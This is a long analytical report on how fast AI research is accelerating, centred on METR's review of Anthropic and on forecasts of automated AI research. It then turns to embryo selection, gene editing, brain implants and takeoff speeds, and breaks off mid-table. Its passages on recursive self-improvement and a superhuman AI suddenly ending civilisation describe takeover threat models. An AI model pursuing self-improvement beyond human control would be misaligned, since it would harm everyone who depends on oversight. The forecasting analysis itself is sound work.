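When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration would come from an error in the starting point.

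A factor of 1.9 also doesn't show that r is below 1. If Anthropic moved once from a slower steady pace to a faster one, its doublings became shorter but are now all the same length, so r is 1 again. According to Brinsa, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump in ability. But r is below 1 only if the pace keeps rising. METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently increased further.

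METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so the 12-month finding depends especially heavily on trust in METR. Anthropic also withheld some data and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that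 conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He added that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

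### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR subjectively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by expanding its training runs more quickly than before. It thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

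One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it AI had caused.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a person who works faster may still have to wait for computing power or a colleague. Under the rough rule from Redwood's estimate, labour 12 times as fast would make progress 2.7 times as fast. Progress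 1.7 times as fast would need labour only about four times as fast.

Other estimates of productivity are lower still:

- Redwood's best guess for research labour at Anthropic, made when Mythos Preview was new, is about 1.55 times, against an average of 4 in Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026.
- In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, which METR's *Featured Research* summarises, the median reported change in the value of people's work was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR suspects that even this is too high.
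- An earlier METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought that figure too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

These studies cover different people, models and kinds of work, so they don't directly contradict one another, but they suggest that answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and how they were framed.

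There is also direct evidence that progress can speed up without much help from AI. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and reported that the models of the time had not significantly helped them, as quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Epoch AI attributes the earlier acceleration in its measures to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for Mythos Preview's high scores besides AI assistance. The scores could be a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after a weak period, or it might have done an unusually large training run, which would bring future progress forward without raising the long-run pace. METR's finding about training runs counts against the last explanation for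 the year as a whole, but leaves the others open.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's published estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn. It estimated 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document released with the model in September), according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi. In the card for Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because METR added data from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

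The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of 2 as a "dramatic acceleration". According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI below 2. A less definite private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

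In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, of METR, concluded from the November study that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. It is hard to tell whether a quantity that could be 1.3 or 3 has crossed a threshold of exactly 2. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

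The risk report also contains a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system that the company calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mythos 5's lower score shows that progress on such a test can be uneven even while a broad index rises.

The task completion rates in OpenAI's November post show that its agents are becoming more useful, but not how much the agents speed up the development of new models. OpenAI's internal capability index allows a rough comparison. It has recently risen by 16.4 points a year, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year on Epoch's index for the whole frontier. That ratio is well below METR's estimate for Anthropic, but the two indices use different tests and cover overlapping periods.

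### Why the feedback may be weaker

Ramez Naam's criticism of the benchmark charts applies here too. If researchers can rely on AI only for short tasks, as his figures suggest, they have to divide the work, supervise it and check the results, and these human steps limit the speed-up. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His argument and METR's therefore rest largely on data from different companies.

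METR's study doesn't settle the disagreement, because its main measure is an index of benchmarks, the kind of evidence that Naam distrusts. METR says that it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, causes other than AI may have mattered more than it thinks, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterward look like acceleration. METR says that it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because growth on the index has sometimes understated the growth in practical effects and AI may soon take over more of the research.

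It seems fairly well established that Anthropic's models have been improving faster than before on tasks with checkable answers. AI is probably a substantial cause of the speedup, though the published evidence for how much it contributed is weak. One year of data is too little to tell whether the improvement will keep speeding itself up.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI could compress a century of technical change into a decade, while institutions speed up far less. Technology as a whole would have to advance ten times faster on average. At that pace, technology would change as much during an 18-month legislative process as it used to in 15 years.

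METR's factor of about 2 is far below 10, and it applies to only one company's AI models. If the pace multiplied by 1.9 every year, it would be 10 times the original in about three and a half years, but one measured increase is no reason to expect that. Even in AI research, a tenfold speed-up would require labour about 300 times as fast, if progress equals the labour speed-up to the power 0.4, as in Redwood's conversion. More computing power for experiments would lower that number.

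Outside software, physical work also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of clinical trials. If AI did everything else instantly, the drug would still take six years, which is 1.7 times as fast. To make development ten times as fast, AI would have to cut the total to one year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim could still hold in a weaker form, because AI might help develop ten times as many drugs at once. After an initial wait of six years, patients would receive new drugs ten times as often, although each would still take six years to develop.

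The same arithmetic supports their point about institutions. If consultation, debate and notice periods take up 12 of the 18 months needed to pass a law, AI that does the rest of the work instantly shortens the process to 12 months, making it 1.5 times as fast. The mismatch would therefore arise even with less than a century of change in a decade. If technology moved three times as fast and lawmaking 1.5 times as fast, technology would change as much during the 12-month process as it used to in three years. Legislatures could sometimes move faster by cutting consultation or debate, but they would lose some of the scrutiny those months provide.

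### When AI might do the research itself

Forecasts of when AI research will be automated differ by several years, partly because forecasters disagree about how much AI helps now. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that if current trends continued, AI agents might within a decade match human researchers on difficult projects lasting months. Some economic models predicted that many years of progress could then happen in months.

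The earliest forecasts extend recent trends. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on the automation of its own research and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year, according to thezvi. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that bottlenecks may appear or the estimates may be wrong. Both forecasts assume that the tasks people still do will be automated as quickly as earlier ones were. Those tasks include choosing goals, where Anthropic reports large remaining gaps.

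AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a simple model to predict when AI could take over all of a leading company's coding. The model takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that the factor is now 2, which leaves a remainder of 1. He considers 1.04 something like a lower bound, which leaves 0.04. Going from 0.04 to 1 takes 4.6 doublings. If the remainder doubles every six months, starting from 1.04 instead of 2 moves the predicted date back by more than two years.

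Redwood's post shows the same sensitivity. Its author's median forecast was four years until automated coding and five years until AI equals people at AI research. Those medians would have fallen to about 1.3 and 2.5 years if Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, but the author doubted that it had. Kwa's model of February 2026, which has only eight parameters, gives a later date, predicting that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, a company target with no stated probability of success.

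Recent experience gives some reason to take the earlier dates seriously. METR's team didn't expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. But Naam finds that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of the real research tasks that AI can now complete. If a legislature began work in November 2026 on a law that took 18 months to come into effect, the law would do so in May 2028. That is after Todd's date for near-full automation and OpenAI's target, but about two years before Redwood's median for automated coding and four years before Kwa's date.

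## How fast human augmentation advances

Genetic methods work on embryos, so about two decades pass before a better method produces a more capable adult. A child born in 2027 will be five in 2032, the latest of the dates above for the automation of AI research. Several proposed techniques would fit many generations of genetic change into a few years, but the resulting children would still have to grow up. Brain implants work on adults, but each one requires an operation, and so does replacing it with a newer model.

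### Embryo selection

Doctors who perform in vitro fertilisation (IVF) collect eggs from a woman, fertilise them in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to her womb. Embryo selection adds a genetic comparison before the transfer:

1. The clinic lets the embryos grow for a few days and removes a few cells from each.
2. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells.
3. Software gives each embryo a polygenic score, which is a prediction of a trait from many genetic variants, each of small effect.
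4. The parents choose an embryo. The clinic transfers it and freezes the others in case the pregnancy fails.

Embryo selection alters no DNA, so the parents could have had the same child by chance. Clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene disorders such as Huntington's disease, where the result is close to a yes or no. Intelligence and height depend on thousands of genetic variants, and choosing an embryo with a high score for either trait only raises the odds of a more intelligent or taller child.

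The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = E(n) × r × σ × 0.71

where

- E(n) is how far the best of n embryos lies above the average, in standard deviations;
- r is the accuracy of the score, meaning its correlation with the trait in the population;
- σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ;
- 0.71 is the square root of one half, because embryos of the same parents have only about half the genetic variance of unrelated people.

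For 10 embryos, E(n) is 1.54. With an accuracy of 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 15 × 0.71, or about 5 IQ points. The last column of the table uses an accuracy of 0.44, which one company's published figures imply.

| Embryos | E(n) | Gain at accuracy 0.3 | Gain at accuracy 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9 points | 7.2 points |
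| 100 | 2.51 | 8.0 points | 11.8 points |
| 200 | 2.75 | 8.8 points | 12.9 points |

Selecting from ten times as many embryos raises the gain by only about 60%, because each new embryo is less likely than the last to be the best so far. *How to Make Superbabies*, an online essay in favour of genetic enhancement, gives similar figures and concludes that larger batches alone will never produce very large gains.

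Most families would gain less than the formula predicts. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, puts the median number of embryos in IVF at around five. The best one may not survive freezing, and the second-best may fail to implant. The analysis calculated a gain of about 3 points for the best of 10 embryos with the scores available then, but only 0.39 and 0.68 points after allowing for losses at each stage in two groups of real patients.

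The scores also predict less well within families. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that they partly reflect environment, because genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances. This helps the scores predict differences between strangers, but not between embryos of the same parents, which would grow up in the same home. Scores are also less accurate for people of non-European ancestry, who are poorly represented in the training data.

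If selection adds 5 IQ points on average, a randomly chosen sibling would still have a higher IQ than the selected one in more than a third of cases, because the difference between two siblings' IQs has a standard deviation of about 15 points.

### Predictions and results since 2014

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected selection for intelligence to become feasible within five to ten years. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports their estimate that the best of 10 embryos would be 11.5 IQ points above a random one. They assumed that the predictable part of IQ varies between sibling embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.71 in the formula above. Their estimate therefore describes what selection could achieve once geneticists had found most of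 the relevant variants.

The first baby whose parents had used polygenic selection was born in mid-2020, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, but accurate prediction has taken longer. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated that the top-scoring embryo in a typical IVF cycle would be about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres above the average. In large families with grown children, they found that the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

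*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a more recent critique, simulated 100 families choosing from 10 embryos each. With a score that explained 14% of the variation within families, the gain was about 6 points. The critique compares this with the difference of about 8 points between one person's results on two sittings of a test. Parents therefore couldn't see the gain in their own child, but it could still be useful across a large group, where the random differences average out.

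Several companies now sell embryo screening, including Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus Genomics. Herasight screens embryos for health risks and for traits such as height, longevity and IQ, according to *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, NPR, 2026). Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

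In September 2026, Nucleus announced a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the score would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain is half as large, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. Nucleus says its score explains 19% of the variation in ability between siblings, after adjusting for the unreliability of the test. That implies a correlation of 0.44 between score and ability, which gives the company's 7 points.

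A week before the announcement, the National Advertising Division, a US industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service could accurately pick out the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The company's figures and the watchdog's finding are compatible, because selecting embryos by score can raise average IQ and still usually miss the embryo with the highest IQ. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all.

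The claimed IQ gain from selecting among five embryos has roughly doubled in seven years, from 2.5 to 5.4 points. It can't double many more times, because another doubling would raise the figure for ten embryos to 14 points, above the 11.5 that Shulman and Bostrom calculated for nearly complete knowledge of the relevant genes.

### Adoption and the length of a generation

Public opinion on reproductive technology has changed quickly before. In polls cited in slides from the US National Academies, 18% of Americans said in 1969 that they would use IVF if they were infertile, and 53% said so in 1978, after the first IVF birth that year. In 2004, 28% approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom expect a similar rise in approval once parents can see healthy children, according to *Iterated embryo selection* on the EA Forum.

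However, approval doesn't reliably predict use. About 1% of US parents used IVF in 2016, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* expresses doubt that even 10% of the population will ever go through such a demanding procedure for selection. Some who do will care more about things other than intelligence. In *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview on diyhpl.us, Jonathan Anomaly explains why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

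If 10% of parents used genetic selection and their children gained 5 IQ points each, the average of the next generation would rise by half a point. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, points out that average IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century without any genetic selection. Effects at the top of the range would be larger, since a group whose average is 5 points higher has nearly three times as many members with an IQ above 145, assuming the same spread.

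A second round of embryo selection has to wait until the first child grows up and has children, which takes 20 to 30 years, so four rounds take about a century. This is why Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with large effects accumulating only over several generations.

### Techniques that could skip generations

The main proposal for avoiding the wait between generations is iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009. Scientists would select the best embryos, take stem cells from them and turn those cells into eggs and sperm. They would then combine these to make new embryos and repeat the process, without anyone being born in between. Shulman and Bostrom allowed up to six months for each round. Five rounds would therefore take up to two and a half years, instead of 100 to 150 years, and could in theory raise a trait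 by several standard deviations.

Each round would reduce genetic diversity, so the process would need many donors to avoid inbreeding. The children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which might put many people off. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a guess of $1 million to $100 million for the cost of the first such embryos.

No one can yet do the central step, growing usable eggs and sperm from stem cells, in humans. Researchers have bred healthy mouse pups this way, but they had produced only immature human eggs when Discover's *How Close Are We To Making Babies from Bone Marrow?* appeared. The US National Academy of Medicine held a workshop on the technique in 2023, and Eli Adashi, who chaired its organising committee, told Medicine@Brown's *Future Fertility* (2024) that it was "not yet at the stage of application". Progress depends partly on how fast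 the cells develop. In Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries*, a researcher who grows miniature ovaries from human stem cells describes feeding them every other day for the several months they take to form follicles, the structures in which eggs mature.

In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported a different method, which replaces the nucleus of a donor egg with that of a skin cell. The team made and fertilised 82 eggs. About 9% grew into early embryos, all with abnormal chromosomes. According to EA Forum, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is that the first child from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells will be born by 2033. A first birth wouldn't make repeated selection possible straight away, because repeating the cycle also repeats any errors.

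The technical survey *Methods for strong human germline engineering* considers several such routes feasible within two decades, and it discusses one of these errors at length. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes are active in the embryo. Cells grown in a dish can have the wrong marks, and the resulting embryo may then develop abnormally or not at all, even if its DNA sequence is excellent.

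Editing would change the DNA directly. *Embryo editing for intelligence*, an abandoned draft from 2016, notes that scientists could edit a single embryo, whereas selection needs a whole batch. However, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that scientists could safely make only about five edits. Each would add about 0.2 IQ points if it hit the variant that causes the effect, but as few as one in ten would. The rest would change neighbouring variants, which predict the trait equally well because they are usually inherited with the causal one, but have no effect themselves. At that rate, five edits would add about 0.1 points. Even if scientists knew exactly which variants were causal, they would need 25 edits to match a 5-point gain from selection.

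That estimate could soon be out of date. In 2019, researchers raised the record for edits in a single cell from about 60 to about 2,600 by targeting a sequence that occurs many times in the genome. Peter Visscher and colleagues predicted in *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025) that editing many disease-related variants in embryos would become feasible within three decades. Disease is an easier target than intelligence because some disease-related variants have much larger effects.

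These techniques would make augmentation advance in jumps. Selection may improve by about a point every few years, but a laboratory that solves egg production could then complete a century's worth of selection in less time than a legislature takes to pass one law. The children would still take two decades to grow up, which would give society time to respond to what they can do, but parents and clinics would have much less time to decide whether to create them.

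### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface is a device that records from or stimulates the brain and connects it to a computer. The best-known ones help people with paralysis. Electrodes detect the pulses of nearby neurons as the person tries to move or speak, and software turns the pulses into cursor movements or words.

In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years over five decades of experiments. At that rate, going from a thousand neurons to a million would take about 70 years. Optical methods have since outpaced that trend in animals. In 2021, a team at Rockefeller University imaged about a million neurons in a mouse's brain, though only about twice a second. The method requires genetically modified neurons and a window in the skull.

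Brain implants in people have kept advancing at close to the old rate. The implant in the BrainGate trial, which began in 2004, had about 100 electrodes. Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, has 1,024. That is a doubling roughly every six years, although electrode count is only a rough guide to the number of neurons recorded, because an electrode may detect several neurons or none.

Communication has sped up faster than that:

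- In 2017, a trial participant typed about 8 words a minute by moving a cursor.
- In 2021, another reached 18 by imagining handwriting.
- In 2023, a Stanford team decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 with a smaller vocabulary.
- In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, got 97.5% of words right at about 32 a minute.

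The speed Stanford's participants reached rose from 8 to 62 words a minute in six years, doubling every two years. They had between about 100 and 260 electrodes throughout, so most of the improvement came from better software and from decoding speech instead of hand movements. The decoding software benefits directly from progress in AI. But a device that decodes attempted speech can't go faster than the person tries to talk, and ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute.

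That ceiling separates restoring a lost function from exceeding normal ability. Someone who can't speak gains enormously from 62 words a minute, but for a healthy person the implant would be slower than speaking. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's view that implants are unlikely to take healthy people far beyond normal ability, because surgery is risky, eyes and voices are already hard to beat, and the brain's own processing is probably the bottleneck. He also doubted that one brain could download knowledge from another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. The speeds reported so far don't contradict his view of enhancement, but they don't test it either, because no trial has tried to enhance a healthy person's thinking.

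The boundary between therapy and enhancement isn't always clear. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* says that giving an 80-year-old the eyesight and stamina of a 20-year-old could plausibly count as either. This matters for regulation because a company can win approval for a device as a treatment, and people may later want it for enhancement.

Surgery and clinical trials limit how fast brain implant hardware advances. Neuralink started in 2016, got permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for its first human trial in May 2023, and planned to follow each participant for about six years. Within weeks of the first operation, most of the implant's electrode threads had pulled out of the brain tissue. Engineers recovered much of the lost performance by rewriting the software, but only later recipients could benefit from changes to the surgery. In April 2025, the FDA cleared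 part of a rival system from Precision Neuroscience to be implanted for up to 30 days.

The number of users is small but growing. In the roughly 25 years before Neuralink, research groups gave fewer than 100 people implants of this kind. Neuralink alone reported 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026.

Carter (2026), in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, argues that regulators are already unprepared. In Singapore, which Carter chose because its regulators are unusually capable, one agency checks whether a medical device is physically safe, another protects personal data, and a third defends computer networks. None is responsible for cases where an attacker uses a working, encrypted device to influence someone's decisions. The paper analyses laws and mandates and doesn't document such an attack. Its claim that the risks spread faster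 than democracies can legislate seems premature for implants, because so few are in use. The claim seems more plausible for consumer headsets, which need no surgery or medical trial.

### Harms that take decades to appear

Genetic augmentation advances slowly, but its harms may appear even more slowly, so problems may not come to light in good time. The first child born after polygenic embryo selection will turn 18 in 2038 and 50 in 2070. If parents chose an embryo in 2026 for its low risk of dementia, nobody will know until the end of the century whether the choice worked.

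If clinics began editing embryos in 2040, and one popular edit caused a disease from the age of 40, the first cases would appear in 2080. If the clinics had given this edit to 36,000 embryos a year, about 1% of current US births, some 1.4 million people would carry it by then, and many would have passed it on to their children. Detection would take 40 years even if the technique hadn't changed in that time. Collingridge's dilemma would then apply in an extreme form, because regulators could not remove the edit from the people who already carried it.

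Selection is less dangerous than editing in this respect because it introduces no new variants. It could still do harm if variants that improve one trait make another worse. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that this is very unlikely for intelligence, because the variants associated with it tend to go with better health. However, genetic studies have linked higher intelligence scores to a somewhat higher chance of autism. Scoring embryos on several traits at once reduces the problem, but only for traits that researchers have measured.

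### Mitochondrial donation in the United Kingdom

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. Any daughter born this way will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

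British law prohibited this treatment until Parliament chose to allow it:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Parliament amends its fertility law so that ministers can later permit the treatment |
| 2011–2014 | An expert panel reviews the evidence on safety three times |
| February 2015 | Both houses of Parliament vote in favour |
| October 2015 | The regulations come into force |
| December 2016 | The fertility regulator approves cautious use |
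| March 2017 | The regulator licenses a clinic in Newcastle |
| 2023 | The regulator confirms the first births |
| July 2025 | The Newcastle team reports eight children |

The regulations came seven years after the first law, and published results came ten years after that. The delay put nobody at risk from the technique, because a ban was in place before the danger arose and clinics couldn't lawfully use the technique in the meantime. Some families, though, went without a treatment they wanted.

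The ban applied only in the United Kingdom. In April 2016, while the British regulator was still deliberating, a boy was born after a New York doctor carried out a version of the procedure in Mexico. The British approach also lets regulators monitor the results. All eight Newcastle children were healthy when the team reported on them, but in some, up to 16% of their mitochondria were faulty ones inherited from their mothers. Doctors will have to watch whether that share grows.

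### Gene-edited children in China

On 25 November 2018, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had been born that autumn. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade pregnancies from edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty.

Some people knew about the pregnancy months before the public did. He Jiankui told the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello about it in April 2018, and Mello objected privately but didn't alert the authorities. The news took seven more months to become public, even though a pregnancy is far easier to notice than a late effect on health.

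The authorities stopped He Jiankui's work within days of the news, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third edited child was born in 2019, from a pregnancy that had begun before his work became public. New laws took longer. A provision on research with human genes and embryos in China's civil code took effect in January 2021, and implanting an edited embryo became a crime in March 2021, 27 months after the news.

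In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing, meaning genetic changes that pass to later generations. In May 2025, three international bodies for cell and gene therapy, including the industry's own association, called for a ten-year moratorium. Companies are pursuing the technology nonetheless. Later that year, the San Francisco start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing. US law already blocks clinical use in practice, because Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for it since December 2015.

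A ten-year moratorium would give laboratories time to measure unintended edits and find out whether the technique works reliably in embryos, but it is too short to show how an edited person fares as an adult. He Jiankui's twins, the oldest edited children, will be only 16 or 17 when a moratorium that began in May 2025 ends.

### Augmentation as a reason to delay AI

Some people who want AI development halted hope to use the time to make humans more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argue for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), have suggested this approach. They believe that today's researchers can't work out how to make superhuman AI safe, but that considerably smarter people might.

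The proposal implies a long wait. The table assumes that people begin to contribute to research at 25.

| Route | Method becomes usable | First children born | They turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among 10 embryos, gain of 5 to 7 points | now | 2027 | 2052 |
| Iterated selection, five rounds | 2033 | 2037 | 2062 |
| Editing of many variants | 2055 | 2056 | 2081 |

The second row uses the Metaculus date for a first birth from lab-grown eggs or sperm, with the optimistic assumption that repeated selection can start soon afterwards. The third uses the end of the three decades that Visscher and colleagues allow for editing, which could come earlier. Selection is available now, but 5 to 7 extra IQ points would probably not produce researchers more capable than the best alive. Methods that worked on adults, such as implants or editing the genes of brain cells, would avoid the wait for children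 to grow up, but nobody has shown that either can raise a healthy person's intelligence.

Keeping AI development halted until 2062 would require an agreement between rival governments to last through nine US presidential elections. An ethical objection is that parents and scientists would be exposing children to unknown risks they couldn't consent to, partly so that the children could solve a problem for everyone else.

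MIRI was once unsure whether smarter people would help. Its *New Paper*, a 2013 post about Shulman and Bostrom's article, suggested that iterated selection might be one of the few ways to raise human intelligence enough to affect how AI turns out, but left open whether the effect would be good. A smarter population might be wiser and more careful, but it might also build powerful AI sooner, because work on capability is easier to divide among many people than work on safety. A halt would remove that danger only while it lasted. If it broke down in 2045, the first children of iterated selection would be eight years old.

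## Whether gradual progress gives warning

People who expect AI to improve gradually often expect some warning of its dangers, because weaker systems should cause smaller harms first. But "gradual" can mean smooth, with no jumps, or slow, with large changes taking a long time. The AI trends in the earlier sections are fairly smooth, but they aren't slow, since the doubling time for software tasks is a little over four months.

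### Smooth but fast

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year (quoted in Kokotajlo's historical note for the research group AI Impacts). At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

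Kokotajlo checked whether the economy had ever doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for such early periods are sparse.

A takeoff can meet Christiano's definition and still leave little time to respond. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that AI output triples every year. The table holds human output constant at 100.

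| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 4 | 104 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |
| 6 | 900 | 1,000 |

Total output first doubles in a single year between years 4 and 5. Over the previous four years it grew by 98%. If human output had grown by just 1% a year, total output would have doubled over those four years, and the takeoff would count as slow. Growth has no sudden jumps, yet AI goes from producing a ninth as much as people to nine times as much in four years. If a legislature began work on a law in year 3, when AI produced a third as much as people, the law would take effect 18 months later, when AI produced 1.7 times as much as people.

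Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares fast but continuous AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The researcher Tom Davidson's model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, then significantly superhuman AI within another year.

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon suggests that a smooth takeoff may finish sooner than one with a jump, because AI helps with AI research all along instead of contributing little until near the end. Raemon would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", and worries that policymakers will hear "slow" and assume they have more time.

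Economic output may also be a poor warning signal. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an annotated debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its usual rate until a superhuman AI suddenly ends human civilisation. He thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep weaker systems from transforming the economy first. For example, trials and approval would still delay a vaccine that AI designed in an hour. If he is right, an official watching for economic output to double in four years would never see it happen.

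### Jumps in the history of technology

The history of other technologies offers some evidence on the separate question of whether AI will improve smoothly at all. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings and the power of explosives.

They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention raises it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend.

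Ten events produced large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

| Event | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
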